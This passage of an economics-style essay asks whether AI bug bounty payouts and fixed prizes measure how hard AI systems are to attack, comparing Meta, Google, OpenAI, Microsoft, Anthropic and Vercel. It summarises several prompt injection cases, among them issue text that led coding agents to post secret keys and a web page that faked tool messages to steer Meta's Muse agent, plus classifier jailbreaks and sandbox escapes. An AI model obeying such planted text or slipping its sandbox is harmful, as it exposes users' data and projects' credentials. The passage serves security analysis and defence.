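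The $5,000 for prompt smuggling supports the same reading. Meta's guidelines don't define the term, but it presumably means getting hidden instructions to a model without showing that anything worse follows. If so, Meta would pay at most $5,000 for a hidden instruction alone and up to $130,000 for one that exposed a user's private content. The same wording might do either, depending on what data the assistant could access. Meta has paid $90,000 for an injection against Muse, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*, so the $5,000 figure alone would give the false impression that Meta considers injections trivial.

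The ceiling for a virtual machine escape is less informative. Meta runs each user's copy of Muse in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer supposed to be sealed off from Meta's systems and other users. UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta’s Muse AI agent before launch* reports that Meta will pay $300,000 for an escape, the highest sum on its list. Koebler's (2026) *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* describes such a flaw, which could have let an ordinary Muse user into sensitive internal databases. An escape can therefore do much more damage than hijacking one assistant, and it is probably also much harder to find, so the higher ceiling would make sense whether Meta priced by harm or by difficulty.

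Google's tiers have the same problem. Google pays up to $20,000 for changing a victim's data through Search, the Gemini app or the main Workspace applications, and up to $15,000 for doing so through a standard product such as the coding agent Jules. Attacks on the flagship products could hurt more people because more people use them, but Google may also defend those products better. In its general bounty rules of March 2025, Google offered $101,010 for remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on Google's servers. That is about five times the top base reward for an AI flaw, but remote code execution is both costlier to achieve and more harmful.

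Meta's method of setting bounties helps to separate harm from difficulty. Its triage team starts from the maximum payout and makes a deduction, decided case by case, for each mitigating factor, which generally means anything that limits how badly the flaw could hurt people. Meta also says that ease of exploitation affects a bounty. This refers to how easily an attacker could use the flaw, which has little to do with how hard it was for the researcher to find.

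Suppose a researcher finds an injection that makes Meta's assistant send a user's messages to a stranger as soon as it reads an email. Meta then adds a confirmation step, so the attack works only if the user also clicks "Allow". If the researcher reports this weaker version, Meta can reduce the payout because the attack needs a click, even though the better defence has made the attack harder to use. So if Meta's average payout dropped from, say, $100,000 to $40,000, its agents might have become harder to attack, though someone looking only at the payouts might conclude that they had become easier.

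An attack that needs no click usually takes more skill to build than one that does, so the researchers who receive the full sum may well have worked hardest. Within one product at one time, a bigger payout could therefore go with a costlier attack. That relation becomes unreliable across companies or when the defences change. OpenAI's 50% rule can also make it unreliable, because an injection's reward drops to nothing if an improved filter cuts its success rate from 60% to 45%.

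### A new price for an old flaw

OpenAI announced its revised security rewards on November 2, 2026. The midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The French technology site Clubic, in *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, repeats OpenAI's example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. The reward for reporting it would rise from $6,500 to $51,577.

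Most of the increase comes from the new base reward, and the rest from bonuses. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives a multiplier of 1.30 for flaws in recent features and 1.15 for a high-quality report. There is also a loyalty bonus, which grows as a researcher advances through five tiers. In OpenAI's example of the largest possible award, an exceptional flaw with a base reward of $100,000 earns $171,925. The loyalty multiplier in the top tier must then be 1.15:

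$$100{,}000 \times 1.30 \times 1.15 \times 1.15 = 171{,}925$$

The same three multipliers raise the $30,000 maximum for an ordinary critical flaw to $51,577.50, which matches the account takeover example. The base reward rose by a factor of about 4.6, and the bonuses multiplied it by another 1.7. A newcomer, who gets no loyalty bonus, would receive $44,850 for an equally good report of the same flaw. The account is equally hard to break into in both cases, and OpenAI pays the difference to keep experienced researchers coming back.

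OpenAI promised to apply the new ranges to reports it had received but not yet rewarded. It also offered to top up bounties it had awarded in the 30 days before the announcement if the findings would have earned more under the new ranges. A researcher who received $6,500 on October 10 for a one-click account takeover would get another $23,500, before any loyalty award, if OpenAI now valued the finding at $30,000. A colleague who received $6,500 for a similar flaw on September 20 would get nothing more. The difficulty of finding the first researcher's flaw did not change between the two payments, so at least one of the two prices, $6,500 or $30,000, must be a poor measure of that difficulty, and both may be.

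Other price changes have been even more obviously temporary. Microsoft added a bonus multiplier for prompt injections of Important or Critical severity, but only during one live hacking event. OpenAI introduced short promotions in 2025 that paid extra for a chosen category of bug. It has also doubled its prize for a universal jailbreak on biological risks to $50,000 and applied the increase to GPT-5.5, which researchers were already testing for the lower amount.

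### Have the easy flaws run out?

Rising rewards could still be a sign of better security. Companies may be raising them because the easy flaws are gone and researchers need to be paid for months of work to find what used to take them days. The back-payments don't rule this out. Flaws in ChatGPT might have become scarcer throughout 2026, and OpenAI might have been slow to adjust its rewards, then generous to people it had recently underpaid.

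TechRadar's *OpenAI is upping its bug bounty rewards as security worries rise* reports that in 2024 Google justified raising its own rewards by arguing that its products had become safer, so bugs took longer to find. If that is accurate, Google's higher rewards were at least partly a sign of stronger defences. But Google was talking about its products in general, before it had a dedicated AI program. The argument applies to injection only if training a model against one wording of an attack also stops many of the others from working.

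OpenAI's stated reasons are different. ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reports that when OpenAI raised its top security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, it said the new figure reflected its commitment to rewarding "meaningful, high-impact security research". In November 2026 OpenAI stressed that reliable demonstrations help its engineers isolate and repair bugs. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* describes the increase as a way to make the program more attractive to individual researchers. Punto Informatico notes that OpenAI's rewards had been rather low compared with its competitors'. A company in that position might raise its rewards to attract researchers away from other bounties, even if its own products were full of easy flaws.

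The scarcity explanation has some indirect support in OpenAI's case. Help Net Security mentions the company's Defense Factory, in which engineers use OpenAI's own models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes. If the models find most of the simple vulnerabilities first, outsiders have to look for difficult ones, and a reward that was adequate in 2025 may no longer be worth their time. This is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have given it as the reason. Testing it would be easier if OpenAI published how many valid reports it received each month and how many hours they took. A fall in reports while the number of active researchers stayed constant would suggest that flaws were running out. A higher reward could also reflect competition for researchers, a larger budget or greater fear of a breach.

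In July 2026, the software platform GitHub replaced its reward ranges with fixed payments, from $250 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one (GitHub, 2026). Its reasons also had little to do with how hard its products are to attack. It wanted fewer and better reports, and it thought ranges created uncertainty for researchers and extra work for its staff. However, SecurityWeek reports that Google has cut some rewards for its Chrome browser amid a surge of AI-driven submissions, which suggests that a company does sometimes adjust its prices when flaws become cheaper to find.

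HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others, recommends that rewards for AI flaws reflect both effort and impact. It suggests a minimum of $5,000 for a critical report, assuming that the system already has some security controls and has had some testing. A client that followed this advice would pay more for attacks on a well-defended system, so the size of its reward would partly reflect difficulty, but an outsider would still have to work out how much of the sum was for effort and how much for impact. HackerOne also advises clients to freeze non-critical updates during the bounty, which would ensure that everyone was attacking the same system.

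Microsoft's prices are the best evidence that difficulty, or at least supply, may matter for prompt injections. In late 2024, Microsoft offered up to $30,000 for critical inference manipulation in Copilot. By April 2026 the maximum was $8,000, while critical code injection, in which an attacker gets a system to run code the attacker chose, could earn $30,000. Microsoft rates both flaws as critical, so the gap is hard to explain by severity alone. Perhaps researchers found so many prompt injections that Microsoft could get all the reports it wanted for less, in which case the low price would suggest that attacks were cheap.

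But there are other explanations. The "critical" rating may cover a wide range of harm, with injections towards the lower end. Microsoft may have decided that another example of a known weakness didn't help its engineers much, or wanted to spread its budget over more reports. In February 2025 it began to pay for moderate flaws, which had previously earned nothing. *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* (2025) lists broader participation as one aim of that month's changes. The program's revision history records a new award table in May 2025 but gives no reason for it.

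The cut makes an unclaimed reward weaker evidence that Copilot is hard to attack. A researcher whose time is worth $100 an hour, and who expects a 50% chance of being paid the full amount, could justify searching for 150 hours under the 2024 ceiling but only 40 hours at $8,000. An injection that takes 60 hours to find would therefore have been worth looking for in 2024 but not in 2026. If nobody reports one in 2026, Copilot may have become harder to attack, or $8,000 may simply be too little to justify the search.

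## What companies have paid for working prompt injections

Companies have paid from $100 to $90,000 for a working prompt injection. Most of the difference seems to come from which company paid and which product was attacked. The known facts give little reason to think the $90,000 attack took about 900 times as much work as the $100 one, as it would have if payouts measured the cost of an attack.

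### Three coding agents

On GitHub, outsiders can open an issue to describe a problem with a software project, or a pull request to propose a change to its code. Some projects use AI agents that read these submissions and review the code or reply. The agents have access to secret keys, such as one for using a paid model at the project's expense. Aonan Guan, a security engineer, found that an attacker could get an agent to reveal those keys by writing instructions in a title, an issue or a comment, an attack he named "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that he had help from two Johns Hopkins University researchers, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, and confirmed the attack on agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub.

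In Google's case, according to Guan's account, reposted by ThreatCluster, the agent received the text of an issue as part of its prompt. After reading the attacker's text, it publicly posted the project's key for Google's Gemini model. The dates below come from BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat*.

| Agent | Guan's report | Payment | Days between | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | October 17, 2025 | November 25, 2025 | 39 | $100 |
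| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | October 29, 2025 | January 20, 2026 | 83 | $1,337 |
| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | February 8, 2026 | March 4, 2026 | 24 | $500 |

Guan's account puts Google's payment at $1,337, though The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes it as undisclosed. The number 1337 is an old hacker spelling of "leet", short for "elite", and Google probably chose it for that reason rather than as an estimate of what the work was worth.

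GitHub's payment is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that payouts follow difficulty. All three agents had defences in the model and its prompt, and GitHub had added filtering of the agent's working environment, a scan for secrets and a firewall on its network connections. Guan got past all of them but received less than half of what Google paid him and his colleagues. He had already broken two similar agents, so the third may have taken him less time than it would have taken a newcomer. Copilot Agent also starts work when someone assigns it an issue, and GitHub may have treated that step as a reason to pay less.

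According to BestHub, GitHub reopened the report on the day it paid, so it must have closed the report earlier. If the report had stayed closed, the recorded price of an attack that got through three extra layers of defence would have been zero.

Anthropic paid the least, $100, for a flaw that it rated 9.4 out of 10, or critical, on the standard severity scale, CVSS. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* calls the payment notably low for that rating and adds that Anthropic's bounty handles flaws in agent tools separately from flaws in the safety of its models. The amount may therefore reflect a lower pay scale for tools. It may also reflect an easy attack, since CVSS gives a higher score to a flaw that is simple to exploit. Not every project was at risk. The article lists the remaining openings as collaborators, comment fields, and projects that use a particular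 GitHub setting for handling outsiders' pull requests.

Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of the three companies published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Guan told her that some users were still "pinned to a vulnerable version", meaning their projects keep running an old release until somebody changes a setting. Once he had published the attack, months after Anthropic settled on its $100 bounty, anyone could have tried it on those projects for almost nothing.

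The payments were also too small to have been the main reason for the work. Google paid $1,337 and credited five people with the report. Split equally, that is about $267 each, or less than three hours' pay at $100 an hour. Guan and his colleagues also got a named attack and coverage in the security press, which may be worth far more to a researcher's career. Their costs could easily have exceeded the $1,937 total from all three bounties.

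### Meta's awards for Muse

Meta offers much larger awards for flaws in its personal agent, Muse, which can read a user's email and calendar and run programs on a cloud computer. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta designed the system assuming the agent may be under attack. The agent runs in an isolated part of the machine and never receives the user's real credentials. A separate control called the Sentinel, which the agent can't override, manages all its interactions with the outside world, and other models check the main model's inputs and outputs for signs of injection. Meta first ran a private bounty, then opened it to everyone when Muse launched on September 8, 2026.

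On November 2, Meta described five of the awards, which eWEEK lists.

| Award | What the flaw allowed | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | Access to conversations and tokens on test machines | A request from outside that passed as an internal one |
| $90,000 | Making Muse do things its safeguards should have blocked | A malicious web page |
| $90,000 | Getting one-time passcodes past an email filter | Specially formatted text |
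| $50,000 | Possible theft of credentials from the Android app | A malicious app |
| $1,000 | Running code with the Mac app's privileges | Access to the victim's computer |

The first $90,000 award is the clearest case of a prompt injection. When Muse opens a web page, its browsing tool sends its results to the model in messages with a particular format. The attacker's page contained text that imitated those messages, so the model treated the text as output from its own tool and did things that Meta had meant to prevent. The award was $40,000 below Meta's maximum for an injection affecting one user. Meta starts from the maximum and makes deductions, so something about the attack presumably limited the harm, but eWEEK doesn't say what.

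Meta says its classifiers now detect the original technique and 100 variations of it, which is more useful than blocking one wording. But eWEEK points out that the disclosure includes no independent check of this result and no false-positive rate (how often the classifiers block harmless pages). An attacker can also try more than 100 variations. The $90,000 payout doesn't show whether the next injection will cost much more to find than the first or about the same.

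The second $90,000 went to someone who got around Muse's filter for login codes. Banks and websites email these short codes to confirm that the right person is logging in, and the filter is supposed to remove them before an attacker can get them through the agent. Getting around the filter and faking a tool's messages are different tasks, so they are unlikely to have taken exactly the same amount of work. More likely, Meta paid the same for both because it judged that the two flaws could do about the same damage.

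The $300,000 award, Meta's largest for an AI agent, was for a login flaw rather than a prompt injection. A proxy, a program that passes requests along, added a label to the requests it handled, and a login check trusted any request with that label. When Meta moved the system, it introduced a second layer of proxies, and requests from outside began to arrive with the trusted label too. A researcher used this to reach the test machines of Meta's employees about four months before launch. An ordinary web service could have had the same flaw, so the award is not evidence of what it costs to make a model obey a stranger's text.

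### What the Muse totals add

Meta has paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings, an average of $18,750. The five disclosed awards total $531,000, or 44% of that amount. The other 59 findings earned about $11,300 each on average, but most of them could have earned much less. If six earned $90,000 each, the remaining 53 would average about $2,400. The published numbers don't show how many of the 64 findings were prompt injections.

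Researchers sent in more than 630 reports, and about one in ten was valid. The payouts average roughly $1,900 per report, valid or not. A researcher with average prospects, whose time is worth $100 an hour, could justify spending about 19 hours on a report. People may spend longer because of the $300,000 headline figure, and a specialist whose reports are valid more often than one time in ten could reasonably do so.

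Muse's average is high by Meta's standards. In 2024 the company paid more than $2.3 million for nearly 600 valid reports out of nearly 10,000, or about $3,800 per valid report (Meta, *Looking back at our Bug Bounty program in 2024*, 2025). In 2025 it paid over $4 million for almost 800 valid reports out of about 13,000, or roughly $5,000 per valid report (Meta, 2025). About 6% of reports were valid in each year, compared with 10% for Muse.

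These comparisons don't show that Muse is harder to attack than Facebook. The average payout may have been higher because of the amount of private data Muse holds. A larger share of reports may have been valid because the people Meta invited to the private bounty were skilled, or because a new product has many flaws to find. In the last case, Meta would be paying nearly four times its usual price for flaws that were easier to find.

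It would also help to know why Meta turned down more than 560 reports. Some were probably nonsense, but others may have been duplicates. If 30 people had independently reported the fake tool messages, the attack would have been easy to find, but Meta would still have recorded only one award of $90,000.

### The click on "allow"

In September 2026, an outside researcher reported another way to attack Muse through a web page. The attack could have given an attacker access to the user's virtual machine, including the emails and files on it. It worked only if the attacker tricked the user into asking Muse to summarize or process a link to the page, and the user then chose "allow" when Muse displayed a security notice.

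Meta first rated the flaw SEV-2 and later lowered it to SEV-3. A spokesperson said the original rating was a mistake, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*. That article calls SEV-2 the second-highest level, while The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* puts it third on a scale of five. Neither article reports a payout. Meta made Muse's safety warning clearer and more prominent in response.

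The click may have reduced the payout as well as the rating. A lower rating doesn't necessarily mean a lower bounty, because the levels are for Meta's internal incidents. But for flaws in its advertising tools, Meta explicitly deducts from a $30,000 maximum for any action the user has to take.

The click matters less to the cost of finding the attack. The researcher would have done the same work to discover that a page could get that far whether one user in two clicks "allow" or one in fifty. But if one in twenty clicks, an attacker has to reach twenty times as many people as with an attack that triggers no notice. Sending links is cheap, and Muse had about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, according to an estimate reported by The Straits Times. A clearer warning might reduce the share of people who click, but the page would still work on those who do.

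### Why one injection earned 900 times as much as another

The likely harm explains Meta's awards fairly well. Meta paid $1,000 for the Mac flaw because the attacker already needed access to the victim's computer, and someone with that access can do a lot of damage without Muse. Meta has paid similar amounts for conventional flaws with similar effects. Rony K. Roy received $78,000 for reporting a set of faulty permission checks that could have exposed people's conversations with Meta's support staff and the files they had attached, according to IBTimes UK's *Ethical Hacker Finds Meta Security Flaw That Could Reveal Support Records*. That is close to the $90,000 Meta paid for the fake tool messages, which exploited a language model rather than ordinary code. Sandeep (2025), in *Bug Bounty Research*, describes a $10,000 award for a flaw in Meta AI that exposed other users' prompts. Prompts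 for an image generator are usually less sensitive than email, so the smaller award makes sense too.

Meta's bounty page says that the company pays for the "maximum security impact found internally". If a researcher reports what looks like a small flaw and Meta's engineers discover that it exposes a whole database, the researcher can be paid for the database exposure. The extra money would reward a discovery that the researcher spent no time on.

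Harm explains much less of the difference in prices between companies. The attack on Anthropic's agent could steal keys and access tokens from a software project. If a stolen token allowed it, an attacker could change the project's code, which could affect everyone who runs the software. Anthropic rated the attack 9.4, which suggests that it took the danger seriously. Even if exposing a private inbox does more harm than exposing a project's keys, the difference is too small to explain a 900-fold gap in price.

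Differences in user interaction don't explain the gap either, because by that measure the $100 attack was at least as dangerous as the $90,000 one. Guan's attack on Anthropic's agent worked through text the agent would read as part of its normal job, while Muse's user had to have the agent visit a malicious page.

The product probably matters more. Muse was a major launch for Meta, aimed at ordinary people who would hand over their email and accounts, and a well-publicized theft in the first weeks could have ruined it. Anthropic's agent was a code-review tool for developers. Meta lists $2,021,160 in rewards for 2026, and if that total includes all the Muse awards, Muse accounts for almost 60% of it. The companies' general pay scales also differ. Meta pays at least $500 for any accepted flaw, five times what Anthropic paid for a critical one.

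Publicity may have played a part, but the evidence is circumstantial. By November, the press had reported the "allow" flaw and a rush to fix other weaknesses before launch, and Meta had paused Muse's sharing feature after sensitive conversations became publicly discoverable. A list of large awards helps show that a company takes security seriously, and it attracts researchers. Anthropic's $100 payment became public because Guan disclosed it.

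The remaining possible explanation for the difference in payouts is that Muse was harder to attack. Its defences were elaborate, and the fake tool messages may have taken months to get right. At $100 an hour, $90,000 would cover 900 hours, or more than 22 weeks of full-time work. But GitHub's Copilot Agent also had several layers of defence, and an attack that got through all of them earned $500, or five hours at the same rate. Muse may be harder to attack, but it would have to be 180 times harder for the payouts to be a fair measure of difficulty, and nothing made public about the two attacks suggests a gap that large. The best test would be to compare the hours the finders spent on each attack.

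### The flaws without a price

The known payouts are a skewed sample because companies have a reason to announce their largest awards and researchers have a reason to complain about small ones. A $4,000 award that both sides considered fair is likely to go unmentioned. The 900-fold spread may therefore exaggerate how much typical payments vary.

Some of the most useful attacks for comparison have no published price. In November 2026, researchers at NebuSec found a chain of flaws that let a malicious web page reach a Muse user's private chats. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, describes the attack but gives no payout. Because the attack closely resembles the $90,000 injection, another payout of $90,000 would support the view that Meta pays according to an attack's effect. A much lower sum might have meant that such attacks had become common or that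 this one had more obstacles.

Bounty totals also leave out flaws found by a company's own staff. UNN, relaying Koebler's reporting, says the virtual machine escape was one of several serious flaws Meta's engineers discovered in the weeks before launch. Security teams worked nights and weekends on the repairs. Meta paid a good deal in salaries to deal with these flaws, but no bounties. At least one was related to an exploit that had come to light in July in the Linux software Muse runs on. Finding that flaw would have taken far less work in August than in June, because somebody else had already done much of it, but Meta's advertised bounty for an escape stayed at $300,000.

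Without a breakdown, Google's reported total of $430,000 for AI flaws is weak evidence of how often people succeed, since it could be 43 reports at $10,000 each or about 320 at $1,337. GitHub notes that some valid reports describe nothing an attacker could exploit but still lead it to make improvements. If other companies also count such reports as valid, they will have more valid findings than working attacks.

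### The finder's cost

Even a fully documented payout, plus whatever the credit was worth, sets at most an upper limit on what the finder expected to spend, and the actual cost can be far lower. In October 2024, Ben Sadeghipour found a flaw in Facebook's advertising platform that let him take control of an internal server, and Meta paid him $100,000, according to TechRadar's *Researcher nets major reward for finding Facebook bug*. If he spent 50 hours on it and his time was worth $100 an hour, the work cost him $5,000, or 5% of the payout.

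It is just as unclear how much work went into the fake tool messages, which may have taken an afternoon or a whole summer to develop. Meta would presumably have paid $90,000 either way, because the damage to a user would have been the same.

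## Fixed prizes for breaking a named safeguard

The sponsor of a fixed prize announces the safeguard, the test of success, the sum and usually the closing date in advance, whereas in an ordinary bounty the company decides what a finding is worth after seeing the report. If a sponsor repeated the offer and changed only the defence, the result would be close to a controlled experiment on how the defence affects the price of breaking it. Anthropic has come nearest to this, though its prizes are for jailbreaks rather than prompt injections.

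### Anthropic's private test and public challenge

Anthropic's prizes are for breaking Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that read a user's messages and Claude's answers and block dangerous material about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To win, an entrant needs a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions.

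The first test opened in August 2024, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated. They tried to get answers to ten questions the model was meant to refuse, for up to $15,000 per report. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours on the test (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

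This prize is fairly good evidence compared with other unclaimed prizes, because many experienced people had access for two months and could expect some money for partial success. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, about $20 per hour of work. Someone whose time is worth $100 an hour would not work at that rate for the money alone, so the prize probably attracted more searching than its size would justify.

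However, the safeguard that survived refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so no company could have sold it. One report also appeared to get answers to every question, but Anthropic traced the result to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this as a universal jailbreak, which is reasonable in a test of the classifier. But a criminal wouldn't care which part had failed, so the whole system was easier to break than the unclaimed prize suggests.

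Anthropic then ran a public challenge from February 3 to 10, 2025, and this time people won. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of the four methods universal and another borderline. It had offered $10,000 for the first complete pass and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak, but it paid $55,000 in total because it also gave prizes to the other two winners.

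Several things had changed since the private test:

- Anyone could enter.
- There were eight questions instead of ten, all about chemical weapons.
- Anthropic had rebuilt the classifiers to refuse far fewer harmless requests, and the demo probably used the new version.
- An automated grader told entrants at once whether an answer was detailed enough. In the private test, they had usually had one retry per report.
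- The prizes were only for the first to succeed, and Anthropic announced them two days after the challenge began.

Any of these might explain why the second safeguard was broken and the first was not. Anthropic thinks the grader made the task easier than a real attack, because a criminal could check an answer only by trying to follow its instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them.

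The cost of the winning attack depends heavily on which participants' hours are included. Anthropic estimated that the 339 participants who had passed at least one question spent 3,700 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $370,000 worth of time for one clearly universal jailbreak, which earned $20,000. All 13,960 users spent more than 10,000 hours, worth over $1 million at the same rate, although many of them were probably just curious.

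### The same prize on successive versions

Anthropic kept offering prizes as it improved the classifiers. In May 2025, it offered up to $25,000 for breaking an unreleased version that guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions, with top prizes between $25,000 and $35,000. In the table, a high-risk finding is an attack that unlocked more than five of the eight questions, and a universal one unlocked all eight, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

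| Safeguard | Attempts | High-risk findings | Of which universal | Hours the finders reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with questions and answers checked separately | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 on average for a universal one |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 for the universal one |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 on average for a high-risk one |
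| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 for the high-risk one |

Few bounties publish how many hours successful finders worked. The available figures suggest that they can spend much less than the prize is worth. At $100 an hour, 27 hours of work costs $2,700, about a tenth of a $25,000 prize. Even the 100-hour attack would have cost $10,000. These figures leave out the time spent by people who tried and failed.

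The production version had the lowest rate of high-risk findings per attempt, but there were too few findings to show that it was the hardest to break. If it had been as weak as the version before it, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 findings on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. Even if it had been as weak as the earliest version in the table, that chance would have been about 12%.

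The hours are a little more informative. Entrants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version without finding a universal jailbreak. If every hour of work has the same chance of producing one, and one takes $m$ hours on average, the chance of finding none is

$$e^{-1736/m}$$

This is 5% when $m$ is about 580. So the result would be unlikely if the average cost were much below 580 hours, or $58,000.

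But hours from different people don't simply add up. If 70 people each gave up after 25 hours, they would have spent 1,750 hours in total, but none of them would have finished an attack that takes one person 100 hours to develop. In the first private test, active participants averaged 26 hours each.

A universal jailbreak can exist even when no one claims the prize for finding it. No entrant found one for the third version in the table, but experts working outside the bounty did, using automated tools and what Cunningham and colleagues call substantial effort. The experts may have spent more than the $35,000 top prize, so the prize could still have been a fair minimum estimate of the attack's cost.

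Anthropic also changed the contest along with the safeguard. For the last two versions, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave entrants sample questions with grading criteria, raised the top prize and paid less for partial success. The four rounds used three different Claude models. These changes probably helped Anthropic find serious flaws, but they make it harder to tell whether a difference between two rounds came from the safeguard.

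### OpenAI's biology prize

In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies and listed a bounty for universal jailbreaks only at Anthropic. OpenAI has since run several rounds. Those for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 had ten questions on biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get the model to answer all ten, and $10,000 for the first team to do it with several prompts.

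For GPT-5.5, OpenAI cut the list from ten questions to five but kept the $25,000 prize. The prompt had to work at the start of a new chat without triggering OpenAI's moderation. The shorter list made the task easier, at least on paper. If a prompt had an independent 80% chance of working on each question, it would work on all ten 11% of the time and on all five 33% of the time. But a prompt that works on one question is likely to work on others, so the real difference is probably smaller.

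OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) drew entrants from a list of trusted researchers and from applicants whom OpenAI vetted. It puts all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. This is reasonable because a working prompt could help someone make a biological weapon, but it means researchers get no public credit. Only the first complete success would earn the full sum, and OpenAI would decide whether to pay for anything less. A researcher who thought she had a 10% chance of winning and valued her time at $100 an hour could justify about 25 hours of work.

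In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the prize to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and made the program permanent but kept it private. The announcement named no winner and gave no reason for the increase. Perhaps nobody had won and OpenAI wanted people to try harder, which would be mildly encouraging about the safeguard. OpenAI might also have wanted to outbid Anthropic, or it might have been more worried about what GPT-5.6 could do. The increase doesn't prove that nobody had won, since the agreement covers findings and a winner might not be free to talk.

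The higher prize also tested GPT-5.5 only briefly. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* (2026) gives the testing period as April 28 to July 27, so $50,000 was on offer for only the last 18 of 90 days. Without knowing how many people entered and how many hours they worked, an outsider can't put a useful minimum on what it costs to break either model's safeguard. The Effective Altruism Forum essay recommends that companies publish examples of the submissions they accept and reject. Even the number of submissions would help, and publishing it would reveal nothing dangerous.

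### Vercel and Cato Networks

Vercel, which hosts websites and software, sells sandboxes, small virtual machines where AI agents can run code that nobody has checked. Vercel (2026) set aside $1 million for people who could break out of one between August 18 and September 1, 2026, with a maximum of $50,000 per report. Anyone could enter, but they had to demonstrate the attack on a live sandbox.

Paulos Yibelo won a top award by breaking out of a sandbox into its host machine. The first accounts placed the flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, but iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* places it in Linux's networking code. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* (2026) reports that many security experts thought the $50,000 award was too little, and that Google had paid another researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, $250,000 for a similar escape. One engineer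 claimed that Yibelo's flaw would fetch $1 million underground, but offered no evidence.

The fivefold gap between Vercel's price and Google's reflects the buyers more than the work. A flaw in Linux can affect many companies, but Vercel was paying to protect one product. Its chief technology officer, Malte Ubl, suggested a fund to reward people who find flaws that "impact everybody". The price gap also doesn't mean such Linux flaws are common. Kim's had been there for 16 years, according to SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*.

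Vercel had earlier offered $50,000 for each new way past a filter meant to block attacks on a well-known flaw in web software. *The Vercel React2Shell Challenge*, by ginoah and Pedhapati, reports that 116 researchers took part and that Vercel paid over $1 million for 20 techniques. Their team earned $170,000. The payouts averaged at least $8,600 per participant, enough to justify 86 hours of searching at $100 an hour. In Anthropic's first test, the average was about $520 per active participant. Vercel offered the same $50,000 for a way past the filter and for an escape from a virtual machine, and it would be surprising if the two took the same amount of work.

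The two-week limit makes the sandbox prize a poor guide to what it costs to develop an escape from scratch. Someone who already had a suitable flaw could claim the money in days, but the prize gave people no reason to start a search that would take three months.

Cato Networks, a security company, offered $10,000 to each of the first three people to compromise an AI workflow protected by AgentSense, its new monitoring tool. Entrants could use prompt injection, so this prize is closer to the attack on a shopping agent than Anthropic's or OpenAI's prizes are. TechRadar's article on the launch, *This security company is offering $10,000*, suggests that Cato wanted early publicity. The offer was cheap advertising, because Cato risked at most $30,000, would learn about a weakness from each winner, and could say so in its sales material if nobody won. Without the number of entrants, the hours they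 spent or the outcome, the offer doesn't support any estimate of what an attack costs.

Vercel also had a commercial interest in its challenge, which ChannelNews' *Vercel met sa Sandbox pour agents IA à l’épreuve des hackers* links to the company's move from tools for web developers into infrastructure for AI agents. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its classifiers worked because it hoped they would let it release more capable models safely. A sponsor's interest undermines the evidence less when the test and results are public, as they were when Anthropic's demo failed.

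### Why a jailbreak prize is a poor guide to injection

Injection is harder than jailbreaking in that the attacker has less control and less feedback. Someone attempting a jailbreak controls the whole conversation, so she can read a refusal and try again with different wording. Someone attacking a shopping agent through a web page controls only the page. He doesn't know exactly what the customer asked for and may never see the agent's reply.

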